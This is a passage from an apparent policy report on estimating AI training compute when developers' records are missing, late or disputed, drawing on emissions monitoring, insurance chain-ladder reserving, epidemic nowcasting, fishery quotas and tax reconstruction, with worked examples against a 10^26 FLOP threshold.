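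A plant with equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from its exhaust may use lower substitute values if it can show that the equipment was working during the gap. When monitor availability is below 80%, for example, the plant can report 1.25 times the highest value it recorded with the equipment running, or the maximum it would expect with the equipment, whichever is greater. Other evidence about the missing hours can therefore lower the default value.

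For some measurements, the conservative default is a low value. Less oxygen in the exhaust means the plant burned more fuel, so operators fill gaps in oxygen readings with the 10th percentile, the 5th percentile or the lowest value. A low default is also conservative for computation that a developer may deduct from its total, so if a log doesn't show how many chip-hours went to evaluations, the default deduction is zero.

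### Why operators keep their monitors running

A plant needs an allowance for every ton, so an inflated substitute value costs its owner money. The cost per missing hour also rises as the gaps accumulate, so an operator whose monitor often fails has more to gain from repairing it than one whose monitor has failed once. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) mentions a belief that this severity explains the programme's near-perfect compliance record, citing earlier work by Schakenbach and colleagues, but does not test it.

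The incentive is weaker under a compute threshold, which doesn't charge developers for each additional FLOP. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, a developer that expects its model to finish at 10^27 will owe the duties anyway, so it loses nothing if the authority overestimates a missing week. An overestimate is also unlikely to push a developer planning a total of 2 × 10^25 over the threshold. The default matters to developers that expect to finish just below the threshold. They have reason to keep good records from the first day, because an overestimate for an early week stays in the running total.

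A training ceiling is more like the emissions case because it limits how much computation the developer can use. Every FLOP the authority adds to the developer's total for a missing hour leaves less for training.

### Defaults in carbon trading and radiation protection

The EU Emissions Trading System for greenhouse gases relies on a general principle, whereas the US rule has a table. According to Better Regulation's *Article 66 Treatment of data gaps for emissions reporting*, an operator with missing data must use an appropriate estimation method to determine "conservative surrogate data" for the period and quantity concerned. If the operator has no written procedure, it must establish one and ask the authority to approve the change to its monitoring plan. An independent verifier later checks whether the operator applied the approved method correctly.

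Faulty data are treated similarly. In its guidance on conservative estimates, the European Commission (2016) quoted a rule from the version of the regulation then in force, which required an operator that found a malfunction in its data handling to correct the rejected data "whilst avoiding underestimation of emissions". For compute, a utilisation log with a known fault would therefore count as a gap, even if it contained a number for every day.

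Article 45 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) places an additional duty on an operator when part of a continuous monitoring system is out of operation for more than five consecutive days in a calendar year. Aircraft operators with gaps on more than 5% of their flights have to inform the authority and improve their methods.

The EU approach is more flexible than the American one and could handle training methods that legislators didn't foresee. But a developer could fill a gap with the compute used on its 95th-percentile day or on its highest day, and both would be conservative compared with the average. That choice can decide whether a total close to the threshold exceeds it. An authority that adopted the EU approach would have to approve each developer's method before training starts, because a developer that chooses a method after losing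 the records already knows which ones keep it below the threshold.

US radiation protection uses a fixed deduction. Under 10 CFR 20.2104, an employer that can't obtain a worker's earlier exposure records must reduce the dose it may allow that worker in the current year. The reduction is 1.25 rem, a unit of radiation dose, for each quarter without records in which the worker could have been exposed. The ordinary annual limit is 5 rem, so a worker with two undocumented quarters has this much left:

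5 − 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 rem

The deduction is exactly a quarter of the annual limit, which is the dose a worker would receive in one quarter if steady exposure used up the whole allowance by the end of the year. The actual dose could be higher, because a worker could receive most of the annual limit in a single quarter. The rule subtracts the deduction from the remaining allowance and leaves the recorded dose unchanged, which makes it easy to apply while the work is still going on.

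A training ceiling has no built-in period like the quarter, but a permit could set one. Suppose the fictional developer may use 10^26 FLOP over 80 days, or 1.25 × 10^24 a day. For eight missing days, the authority would deduct 10^25 FLOP. But the developer's 50,000 chips, at 40% utilisation, perform about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so the deduction would miss more than 25% of the compute used. A deduction based on the permitted pace works only if the developer can't greatly exceed it. For compute, it would be safer to base the deduction on the speed of the installed chips.

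### The EU rule for modified models

The EU's AI guidelines contain a default for a figure that another company holds. Under the one-third test for modified models, the cutoff depends on the original model's training compute, which the modifying company often doesn't know. If it can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it either, the European Commission replaces the unknown quantity with a threshold:

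- If the original model is classed as posing systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- For any other general-purpose model, the cutoff is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

The Commission generally considers a model to be general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, images or video.

Both defaults are strict because they assume the original is the smallest model that the compute criteria would place in its class. For an original the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the default is about a quarter of the true cutoff. The gap can be far larger for models without systemic risk, whose training compute may range from 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. For an original trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true cutoff is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, ninety times the default.

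When the original model's training compute is unknown, the cautious assumption is a low value, because it lowers the cutoff and brings more modifications under the rules.

The defaults are also strict in absolute terms. The fictional developer's cluster would reach 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in just under two days, and 3.3 × 10^22 in 28 minutes. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls one third a high threshold that most fine-tuning won't meet. That is fair when the modifying company knows the original model's compute, but much less so when it has to use the default for a large model trained on just under 10^25 FLOP.

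The assumption can occasionally err the other way, because the Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. If such a model was trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the true cutoff would be 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and a modification using 3 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed it but fall below the default cutoff.

In most cases, though, the company that modifies a model gains nothing by not knowing the original model's training compute. It has good reason to ask the original provider for the figure, or to estimate it from the number of parameters and tokens. But the original provider has no such reason to answer, and a small company can't make a large one publish its training compute. A power plant owner that pays for missing sulphur dioxide readings, by contrast, can repair the monitor. If the Commission wants the default to produce better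 records, it also needs a way to get the figure from the original provider.

### Eight missing days

Suppose the authority reviews the fictional developer's training run after 56 days and finds records for only 48 of them. On the recorded days the chips ran at an average of 40% utilisation, and at 50% on the best day. At peak speed, the 50,000 chips would perform about 4.27 × 10^24 FLOP a day. If U is the utilisation that the authority assumes for the missing days, the total is

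C = 8.2 × 10^25 + 8 × U × 4.27 × 10^24

| Default for the missing days | U | Total (FLOP) | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 8.2 × 10^25 | No |
| Average of the recorded days | 40% | 9.6 × 10^25 | No |
| Highest recorded day | 50% | 9.9 × 10^25 | No |
| Top of the typical range for language models | 60% | 1.03 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Peak speed | 100% | 1.16 × 10^26 | Yes |

Every row uses the same records for the 48 days, so whether the model has crossed the threshold depends only on the default. It has crossed if the assumed utilisation is above about 53%.

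The developer has records for 48 of 56 days, an availability of 85.7%. For availability between 80% and 90%, the sulphur dioxide table uses the highest recorded value, which would keep the model's total just below 10^26 FLOP. But the power plant rule uses hourly data, and utilisation in the highest hour is likely to be above that of the highest day. If the log is hourly and its highest hour was at 55%, the total rises to 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the threshold. A rule for compute would therefore have to specify the length of the recording interval as well as the percentile.

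The timing of the gap matters too, if the authority follows the American rules to the letter:

- If days 1 to 8 are missing, the log has no earlier readings. The authority enters peak speed, and the total is 1.16 × 10^26 FLOP.
- If days 11 to 18 are missing, the developer hasn't yet recorded 720 hours. The authority enters the average of the hours on either side of the gap, and at 40% the total is 9.6 × 10^25.
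- If days 41 to 48 are missing, availability falls from 100% to 83% during the gap. The authority uses the 90th percentile for the first two days or so, then the 95th percentile, then the highest recorded value. If these are 45%, 47% and 50%, the total is 9.8 × 10^25.

A developer that knew these rules and wanted to hide some computation would lose its records in the third week rather than the first. The lenient starting rule may do little damage at a power plant that operates for decades, but 30 days is more than half of this training run, so the authority should probably apply the stricter defaults to compute from the beginning.

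The authority also has to decide whether to measure availability by cluster or by model. If it uses the cluster's last 8,760 operating hours and the records are otherwise complete, eight missing days leave availability at 97.8%. The authority would then use the 90th percentile for the whole gap, which gives 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP at 45% utilisation. A developer with a long, clean record could therefore rely on it during the one run that matters. Measuring availability separately for each model prevents this, but it treats an honest failure in a short run more harshly.

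Peak speed is a true maximum only if the authority knows the number format. If the developer switched to 8-bit arithmetic during the missing days, roughly doubling the peak, the highest possible total rises from 1.16 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

An overestimate matters most under a ceiling. Compared with using the average, filling the gaps with the highest recorded day makes the developer lose two days of training, and filling them with peak speed makes it lose twelve, which is a heavy loss for a developer whose disk failed. The 60% default looks like a reasonable compromise for both kinds of threshold. It covers the range that Erben and colleagues consider typical for language models, and an honest developer would lose four days of training under a ceiling. Peak speed is better reserved for a developer that loses records repeatedly, or whose missing days follow a change of chips or number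 format.

### Whether gaps are innocent

An average is the natural default if records go missing at random, because the recorded days then represent the missing ones fairly. But the average is too low if a developer tends to lose the records of its busiest days. Nobody seems to have studied this for training compute, but there is good evidence from air pollution.

In the United States, state and local agencies operate the monitors used to determine whether an area meets federal air quality standards, and an area that fails to meet the standards faces expensive restrictions. A monitor is typically allowed to miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings in a quarter. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ignores the missing days, which amounts to assuming that they were like the others. Many of the agencies also forecast pollution, so they know when a bad day is coming.

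Mu and colleagues began with a monitor on a firehouse in Jersey City. It stopped recording for 13 days in September 2013, when officials closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge and caused huge traffic jams. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. To test whether the monitor tended to fail when pollution was high, the economists looked at 21 pollution alerts the city issued between 2007 and 2014, comparing the seven days around each alert with days 11 to 30 days away from it. The monitor produced data 88% of the time on the more distant days. The rate was 10 percentage points lower around the alerts, and almost 29 points lower on the day of an alert and the day before.

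To find out whether chance could explain the drop, they moved the alerts to random dates and repeated the comparison 5,000 times. Only 1.4% of these trials produced a difference as large as the real one.

They then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, using data from 2004 to 2015. Results were significant at the 5% level for 11.7% of the monitors, more than twice the share expected if alerts made no difference. After a correction for the large number of tests, 5.2% remained significant. The suspicious monitors were concentrated in certain places, with 23 of 86 in Phoenix and 1 of 29 in Chicago. They were also more common in counties that had violated the federal standards.

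The economists also estimated pollution on the missing days from readings at other monitors within 20 miles, which was possible for 38.6% of the gaps in the fine-particle data. At the suspicious monitors, 23% of these days would have exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the level of the annual standard, and heavily polluted days were more common among the missing days than among the recorded ones. At the other monitors, pollution was similar on missing and recorded days.

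These results don't prove that anyone switched off a monitor to deceive the EPA, whose officials suggested that agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. Mu and colleagues found that weather did not help predict which days would be missing, which makes technical explanations less likely. Whatever the motive, an average that leaves out the worst days is too low. Most monitors in the study behaved normally, so an authority that treated every gap as fraud would usually be wrong.

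Two other studies support the same conclusion. Some US air-quality monitors record only every sixth day, on a schedule known in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air in those areas was significantly worse on the days in between, apparently because local polluters polluted less when the monitor was on. Even a complete, accurate set of scheduled readings then gives a misleading average. Crippa, Berg and Rigobon (2026), in *Corporate Omissions*, found that from 2012 to 2023, US public companies with higher carbon emissions were less likely to disclose them.

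AI developers can choose their gaps more easily than the agencies could, because a developer schedules its own training and knows exactly which days will be busiest, while an agency has to forecast pollution. The agencies, however, faced a weak rule, under which a missing day had no effect on the average. A tiered default would change that incentive for developers.

### How far tiered defaults help

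A developer gains from losing a day's record if it used more computation that day than the default adds. Setting the default at the chips' peak speed for the right number format therefore removes the gain for chips that the authority knows about. If the default is the highest recorded day, the developer gains only if it exceeded that level during the gap. In the running case, eight hidden days at 60% utilisation would bring the true total to 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP, while the authority would record 9.9 × 10^25.

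The tiers are weakest for short gaps in an otherwise good record. Mu and colleagues include a simple model of a party that reports on itself, and it explains why. The party reports every violation only if

p_m′(0) ≥ c + p_v′(n_v)

The left side is the penalty for the first missing observation. On the right, c is the cost of making an observation, and p_v′(n_v) is the additional fine for reporting the last of n_v violations. The penalty for the first missing observation therefore has to be large. In the sulphur dioxide table it is small, because an operator with high availability can fill a gap of up to a day with the average of the neighbouring hours.

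The possible loss is at least limited. Suppose the fictional developer keeps its availability at 95% over 56 days and places all its short gaps in periods when the chips run at 60%, with ordinary hours at 40% on either side. It can then conceal this much:

0.05 × 56 × (0.60 − 0.40) × 4.27 × 10^24 ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a day and a half of training, which is small compared with the EU's 30% margin. If the authority instead followed the EPA's practice for air monitors, allowing 25% of the record to be missing and filling the gaps with the average, the developer could conceal 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or a week of training. An authority worried about even the smaller amount could drop the neighbouring-hours rule and use the 90th percentile for every gap.

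The Jersey City monitor had data for 88% of days, which would have put it in the 80% to 90% band of the sulphur dioxide table. If the EPA had applied that table, it would have filled each gap with the highest reading from the last 720 recorded hours. Switching the monitor off would then have made the area look worse on most days, and would have made it look cleaner only when the air was dirtier than at any time in those 720 hours.

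Mu and colleagues suggest a milder alternative for air quality, in which the EPA estimates missing values from nearby monitors or satellite data and investigates if the estimates look bad. This method needs an independent measurement that closely tracks the missing quantity. Readings from neighbouring monitors explained 81% of the variation in fine particles. Data centres have no equivalent, because a neighbouring cluster may belong to another company and run on a different schedule. A data centre's electricity meter is the nearest substitute, but it can't show which model the chips were training.

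The statistical test is also hard to apply to training runs. The Jersey City result rests on 21 alerts over seven years, while a training run may last two months and have a single gap. No test can show from timing alone that one gap is suspicious. If an authority collected gaps from many developers over several years, it could compare them with training schedules and look for developers whose records tend to fail during heavy use. Until then, it has to rely mainly on the default value.

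No default protects against a false claim that the chips were idle. The sulphur dioxide rule counts only the hours when the plant operated. Under a similar rule, a developer that said its cluster was down for eight days would have no default applied to those days. The authority should require evidence of the shutdown and apply the default if there is none. A default also can't cover chips that the authority doesn't know about. The formula for the eight missing days multiplies U by the peak speed of 50,000 chips. If the developer had another 10,000 elsewhere, even the peak-speed total would leave out the computation done on them.

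## Correcting a running total for reports still to come

When a report is merely late, the authority needs a temporary estimate instead of a default value. If it knows what share of a month's computation providers have usually reported by that point in the reporting cycle, it can divide the amount reported so far by that share. Insurers make this correction for accidents not yet reported to them, and epidemiologists make it for infections that hospitals and laboratories have yet to report.

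### The reporting triangle

Insurers' standard technique is the chain-ladder method. Mack (1993), in *Distribution-Free Calculation of the Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates*, called it probably the most popular way to estimate claims "incurred but not reported", mainly because it is simple. The insurer draws up a table with a row for each year in which accidents happened and a column for each number of years since then. Each cell holds the claims from that row's accidents known by that point. Recent rows are shorter because their later columns lie in the future, so the filled cells form a triangle. Epidemiologists use an equivalent table for disease cases, which they call a reporting triangle.

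Suppose a second fictional developer rents chips from several compute providers, whose reports arrive gradually over 90 days. For each 30-day month, the authority has recorded how much training compute it knew of at each age (the time since the month's first day), in units of 10^25 FLOP. Month 5 has just ended.

| Month | After 30 days | After 60 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
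| 2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | |
| 5 | 1.5 | | |

The next step is to work out how much a month's total normally grows from one age to the next. *Supervising the Chain Ladder* (2026) defines this ratio as the sum of one column divided by the sum of the column before it, using only the rows in which both figures are known:

- from 30 to 60 days: (1.7 + 1.5 + 2.4 + 2.4) / (1.1 + 0.9 + 1.4 + 1.6) = 8.0 / 5.0 = 1.6
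- from 60 to 90 days: (2.0 + 2.0 + 3.0) / (1.7 + 1.5 + 2.4) = 7.0 / 5.6 = 1.25

A month that is 60 days old will therefore grow by a factor of 1.25, which means that the authority has seen 1 / 1.25, or 80%, of it. A month that is 30 days old will grow by 1.6 × 1.25 = 2, so the authority has seen 50%. The estimate follows directly:

estimated total = amount reported so far / share normally reported by that age

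The chain ladder method makes fewer assumptions than most statistical models. Mack showed that it is justified if a period's expected growth is proportional to the claims total already known for that period, and if different periods are independent. Under those conditions, the estimated ratios are right on average. A major change in how the insurer handles claims breaks the second condition because it affects every open period at once. *Measuring the Variability of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (1997) includes a test for such changes.

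Epidemiologists reached much the same calculation from a different starting problem. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) treats Mack's insurance problem and a 1994 paper by Lawless, on events that have occurred but not been reported, as two cases of nowcasting, which means estimating the present from incomplete reports. *Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak* applies Lawless's approach to an epidemic and explains why reporting delays are easy to underestimate. Every report received so far for month 5 arrived within 30 days, so an authority that averaged those delays would think its providers report faster than they do, because the slower reports are still missing. Statisticians call this right-truncation, and the triangle avoids it by comparing months only at ages that both have reached.

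### Three months of training

Months 1 and 2 in the table belong to an earlier model. The developer began its current run in month 3, and the authority wants to know how close the new model's training compute is to 10^26 FLOP.

| Month | Reported (10^25 FLOP) | Share normally reported | Estimated total (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 100% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 80% | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 50% | 3.0 |
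| Sum | 6.9 | | 9.0 |

The developer appears to be slowing down in the raw reports. The corrected figures show that it used the same amount of compute every month, for a total of 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about ten days of training away from the threshold.

The 50% share is an estimate. In the three months with complete records, the share reported after 30 days was 55%, 45% and 47%. If the true share for month 5 may be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the month's total lies between 1.5 / 0.6 = 2.5 and 1.5 / 0.4 = 3.75 (× 10^25 FLOP), and the model's total lies between 8.5 × 10^25 and 9.75 × 10^25 FLOP. The range extends further above the 50% estimate than below it because the reported compute is divided by the share. If the share were 37.5%, the model would already have reached 10^26 FLOP.

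Month 4 is uncertain too. If its share could be as low as 70%, its total could be as high as 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the top of the range for the model rises to about 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP. A provider with a backlog would probably be late with its reports for both months, so the authority can't assume the two errors will offset each other.

An authority that wants a conservative estimate could use the lowest share it has observed. Using 45% instead of 50% for month 5 gives a total of 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP. However, three complete months provide only limited evidence of the worst case.

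### How accurate such corrections are

Mack's main contribution was a formula for the standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically lies from the truth. When he tried it on two sets of insurance data, the standard error was 13% of all outstanding claims in the more regular set and 26% in the other, which came from mortgage guarantees. If the same percentages applied to the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP that the developer's providers have yet to report, the standard error would be about 2.7 × 10^24 or 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP. With the larger figure, a total two standard errors above the estimate would just exceed 10^26 FLOP.

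The figures for the latest year are much worse than these overall ones. In the mortgage data, claims had grown by a factor of 2.2 to 24.7 between the first and second years. The insurer had seen less than 1% of the expected claims for the latest year, and the standard error was 133% of the claims still expected. Scaling up a very small share produces little more than a guess, so an authority gains a lot from getting even half of the reports promptly.

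The standard error also assumes that reporting continues as before. Mack warned that it leaves out the risk that the model is wrong or that the future differs from the past. Some evidence of how much this matters comes from *What Paid Triangles Identify about Reserve Uncertainty* (Van Oirbeek, 2026), which tested several methods on filings by US insurers. None of the methods that used only the amounts paid gave ranges that contained the outcome as often as they should have. Actual claims fell below the range far more often than above it, so the usual correction was too high for those insurers.

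COVID-19 in Germany provides a real-world test of correcting for late reports. In late 2021 the government tied restrictions to the number of people in hospital with the virus, with thresholds at 3, 6 and 9 per 100,000 inhabitants over seven days. Officials counted each patient under the date a health authority registered the positive test, so a patient admitted a week later raised the figure for that earlier date. *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) found that the figure published on the same day covered only 50–60% of the eventual total. It covered about 85% after 14 days, and more than 3% was still missing after 70 days.

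Eight teams published corrected estimates in real time every day from November 2021 to April 2022. Most cut the error of the raw figures by about 80%, and the best by about 90%. But almost all their ranges were too narrow, and the estimates tended to be slightly low. Most teams assumed reports stop after about 40 days, which left out the slowest ones. The same mistake could affect compute totals. If providers' reports in the three-month example were only 97% complete after 90 days, the total would be 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 9.0 × 10^25.

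The two teams with the most reliable ranges had based them on the errors of their own earlier estimates. Amaral, Wolffram and colleagues later applied this idea to all eight methods in *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* (2025). They compared past estimates with the final figures and used the differences to rescale the estimated part still to be reported, which improved nearly every method. An authority could do the same for compute if it kept all its estimates and checked them once the reports were complete.

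The German officials applied the thresholds to the raw figures first published. Same-day reporting was more than 75% complete in Bremen and less than 50% complete in Saxony, so a published value of 5 typically meant a final value below 6.7 in Bremen and above 10 in Saxony. Saxony could therefore pass the highest threshold while its published figure was still below the middle one. An authority that compares uncorrected compute totals with 10^26 FLOP makes the same mistake, and in effect sets a higher threshold for developers whose providers report slowly.

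Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the chain-ladder method on the German data in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*. Their 95% ranges contained the final figure 96% of the time. They ran the test after the event, without deadlines or broken data feeds, so live results would probably be somewhat worse. While checking their software against one of the original eight methods, they found a programming error in that method. Correcting it reduced the method's error score by about 12% at national level. A regulator whose decisions depend on such a calculation should publish the code.

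### Closing a fishery on a projection

Delay correction estimates what has already happened, but fisheries managers also have to forecast the catch, because they need to close a season before boats reach the quota. Recreational fishing for red snapper in the Gulf of Mexico is an extreme case. The main federal survey of anglers covers two months at a time and produces its first estimates about 45 days after each period ends, so the National Marine Fisheries Service learns in mid-August what people caught in June. In 2016 the federal season for private boats lasted 11 days in June, so the agency had to set its length beforehand from the catch rates of earlier years.

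To leave room for error, the agency aimed for a catch 20% below the quota. According to the final figures, the 2016 recreational catch was 129,906 pounds above the quota, and so more than a quarter above the target. Because the stock was still depleted, the agency had to subtract the excess from the 2017 quota, which reduced the share for private boats from 3.885 million pounds to about 3.755 million. The target for private boats, again 20% lower, was about 3.0 million. The agency announced a three-day season, which the Department of Commerce later extended by 39 days.

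A compute authority also has to project usage when reports stop at a certain date. The first fictional developer, with its 50,000 chips, had used 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP by day 30, and its provider had reported nothing more by day 58. Because the authority has no partial figure for the last 28 days to scale up, it can only extend the earlier rate of 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP a day, which gives a total of 9.9 × 10^25. If the developer had added 10,000 chips on day 31, the true total would be about 1.09 × 10^26.

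Deducting the excess from the next quota works better for fishing than for AI training. A smaller catch in 2017 helps the stock recover from overfishing in 2016, but a lower allowance for a developer's next model does not affect the model it has already trained past the ceiling. The deduction would still remove part of the benefit of overshooting if the developer plans to train another model and needs the whole allowance for it. A trigger threshold sets no quota, so this correction is not available under one.

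### Replacing estimates with meter readings

Great Britain's electricity market recalculates each day's consumption several times. Suppliers pay for what their customers use in each half hour, but traditional meters show only the total since the last reading. Elexon, the company that administers this settlement process, starts with estimates based on each customer's past use and a standard daily pattern, then replaces them as readings come in.

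Under the long-standing timetable, the first full settlement happens about 16 working days after the day of use. Elexon repeats the calculation after about 39, 84, 154 and 292 working days (the last is about 14 months), and suppliers pay or receive the difference each time. Under the market's rules, 97% of the energy used by these customers should be based on actual readings by the final run. A reform now being phased in uses half-hourly data from smart meters and is meant to bring the final run forward to about four months.

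Fixed dates would help a compute authority as well. If it recalculated every developer's total 30, 60 and 90 days after the start of each month and kept the old versions, it would build up a reporting triangle without extra work. Everyone would also know in advance when a figure could still change. But settlement can be slow because suppliers can correct any error with a payment. Even the shortened timetable is about twice as long as the 58 days the first fictional developer takes to reach 10^26 FLOP.

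### Where the method fails for AI training

Insurers and hospitals handle large numbers of similar cases, which makes the average delay fairly stable. But a developer may have only three or four compute providers, each sending one statement a month. "50% complete" may then mean that the largest provider has reported and the others have not.

Suppose that in the three-month example one provider normally supplies half of the chips and reports within 30 days, while two slower providers supply the rest. In month 5 the developer moves work to the slower providers, so the faster provider accounts for only 30% of the month's 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The authority receives reports of 0.9 × 10^25, divides by the usual 0.5 and gets 1.8 × 10^25. Its total for the model is 7.8 × 10^25, but the developer has used 9.0 × 10^25, as before.

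The authority can reduce this problem by tracking each provider's figures separately. It would then see that the prompt provider's figure had dropped and that the other two had reported nothing. But the basic formula fails for a provider that has reported nothing, because dividing zero by any share gives an estimate of zero. Johnson and colleagues had to add a special adjustment for such cases. With so few providers, it is easier to telephone the late ones.

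Growth alone does little to distort the estimate, because if a developer doubles its computation and its providers report at the usual pace, both the reported amount and the estimate double. The correction fails when growth changes the pattern of delays, as it may when a developer signs up a new provider or opens its own data centre. Something similar happened in Saxony in November 2021, when hospitals were overwhelmed and reporting broke down. Most of the eight teams assumed the usual delays and so underestimated the number of patients when an accurate count mattered most.

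The available history is also short. By default, the software of Johnson and colleagues uses data covering three times the longest delay, half to estimate the delays and half to measure past errors. With a maximum delay of 90 days, that is nine months of data, but a large training run may last two months. Halving the history raised their error score by 8%. Van Oirbeek shows that more data of the ordinary kind may not be enough. He looked at triangles with ten rows, where each accident year counts as a single observation of how much whole years differ from one another. Even with outside information about the expected level of claims, the highest of the middle 80% of his estimates of that variation was at least 4.7 times the lowest.

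An authority could fill in a developer's missing history with data from other developers, but Johnson and colleagues found that this kind of borrowing usually made estimates worse. When they applied national reporting delays to each age group, the error score rose by 14% overall. It more than doubled for children under five, who had few cases and whose reports arrived faster than average. If a developer's providers report 50% of its usage after 30 days, but the authority assumes the 80% typical of its competitors, it would estimate month 5 at 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.0 × 10^25.

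An early indicator may be more useful than a longer history. The most accurate of the German teams estimated hospital patients from the number of positive tests, which officials knew sooner. A compute authority could use the chip-hours that a developer has booked for the month, since a provider knows those before the month begins. But the indicator has to keep a steady relation to the quantity being estimated. When the milder Omicron variant spread in January 2022, a smaller share of people who tested positive went to hospital, and that team's estimates became too high. Estimates based on booked chip-hours would also be wrong if the developer left chips idle or switched to a different number format.

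The most serious difference is that the parties who report on AI training can choose when to do so. Hospitals had no reason to hide patients from the health authorities. A developer close to a threshold gains from delay, and the correction magnifies the gain. With an assumed share of 50%, every FLOP that the authority doesn't hear about in the first 30 days lowers its estimate by two. In general,

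estimated total = true total × (actual share reported / assumed share)

If the developer persuades its providers to report only 25% of month 5's usage on time, the authority sees 0.75 × 10^25 FLOP and estimates 1.5 × 10^25. It then puts the model's total at 7.5 × 10^25 instead of 9.0 × 10^25. The authority discovers the error as the remaining reports arrive, but by the end of month 6 the developer has used another 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP and passed 10^26. This is easiest for a developer with a long record of punctual reporting, because the authority has the most confidence in its usual on-time share.

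Delay correction should apply only to reports that are not yet due. The rule could require each provider to send its monthly statement directly to the authority by a set deadline, so that the developer can't hold it back. If a statement missed its deadline, the authority would treat it as missing and enter a default value until the real figure arrived. A high enough default would give the developer a reason to press its providers to report on time.

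## Reconstructing use when the developer's records are absent or disputed

Default values and delay corrections both start from a partial record, so they help little if a developer sends nothing or sends a complete log that the authority doesn't believe. The authority then has to reconstruct the total from evidence that the developer doesn't control. Tax collectors have long done this, and two UN systems do it for national governments.

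### Tax assessments without reliable books

Under section 73 of the UK's Value Added Tax Act 1994, the tax authority may assess what a business owes "to the best of their judgment" if the business files no return, fails to keep proper documents, or files a return that appears incomplete or wrong. Such an assessment can rest on little evidence. In *Van Boeckel v Customs and Excise Commissioners* (1981), officers had sampled a pub landlord's purchases over a few weeks and used them to estimate his bar takings. The High Court upheld the assessment despite his objection that the sample was too short. Officials need some material to work from and must judge it honestly, but they don't have to investigate exhaustively. Their estimate should favour neither side. A taxpayer who disagrees can appeal to a tribunal, but must normally show the correct amount.

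An authority could estimate a training run's total compute from a sample. One week of provider logs from the fictional developer's 50,000 chips would show about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP over 58 days. A week in which the developer was still installing chips would give a much lower estimate.

US prosecutors use a different technique, the net-worth method, which infers income from the growth of a person's wealth:

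taxable income ≈ increase in net worth + living expenses − non-taxable receipts

According to the *Criminal Tax Manual*, a handbook for US prosecutors, the net worth method is useful for approximating income that the government can't establish through direct evidence. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Holland v. United States* (1954). The government calculated that a married couple's net worth had grown by $32,000 in 1948, a year for which they had reported $10,211 of taxable income. The couple said the calculation left out $104,000 in cash that they had saved before 1933. If they had bought new assets with old savings, the apparent growth in their net worth would not have been income.

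The government had no direct evidence against the cash. It showed that the couple had endured hardship between 1926 and 1940, which was hard to reconcile with a fortune in banknotes. They had paid for hotel improvements and other assets in instalments, and tax returns going back to 1913 showed too little income for large savings. The Court upheld their conviction, but it warned that the method could trap innocent people and set conditions for its use:

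- The government must establish the opening net worth with reasonable certainty.
- It should investigate relevant explanations from the taxpayer. If it doesn't, the judge may treat them as true.
- It needs evidence that the increase came from taxable income, such as a likely source.
- It must prove wilfulness separately, because an understatement alone doesn't show intent.

The government doesn't have to rule out every possible gift, loan or inheritance if the taxpayer offers no explanation, since the taxpayer knows best where the money came from. In *United States v. Massei* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors also don't have to prove a likely source of the income if the evidence rules out all non-taxable sources. Because a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, remaining uncertainty favours the taxpayer.

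The opening figure matters for compute too. If a provider's records start on day 11 of a run, the authority has to find out what the chips did in the first ten days, when they could have performed 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The duty to investigate explanations would also apply to compute. A developer billed for far more chip-hours than its reported training would need may say that the rest went to serving customers. The authority should then ask for records of customer traffic, which the developer ought to have if the explanation is true.

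In Holland, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to confine the net-worth method to taxpayers with missing or inadequate books. A compute rule should likewise let the authority reconstruct a total when it doubts a developer's records, even if they are complete and look consistent.

### Adjusting national greenhouse-gas inventories

Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, industrialised countries reported their emissions each year and teams of experts reviewed the figures. Decision 20/CMP.1, published by the UNFCCC, the UN's climate-change body, sets out how the teams can replace an estimate that is missing, doesn't follow the agreed methods, or is explained too poorly to check.

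The guidance lists five methods in order of preference. A team first tries a standard calculation, which multiplies an activity, such as tonnes of fuel burned, by a default emission factor. If that isn't possible, it extends the country's earlier figures or, failing that, extends them using a related quantity such as economic output. The fourth method estimates emissions of one gas or source from those of another, and the fifth uses an average rate from similar countries. That average should include only countries whose own data passed review without adjustment.

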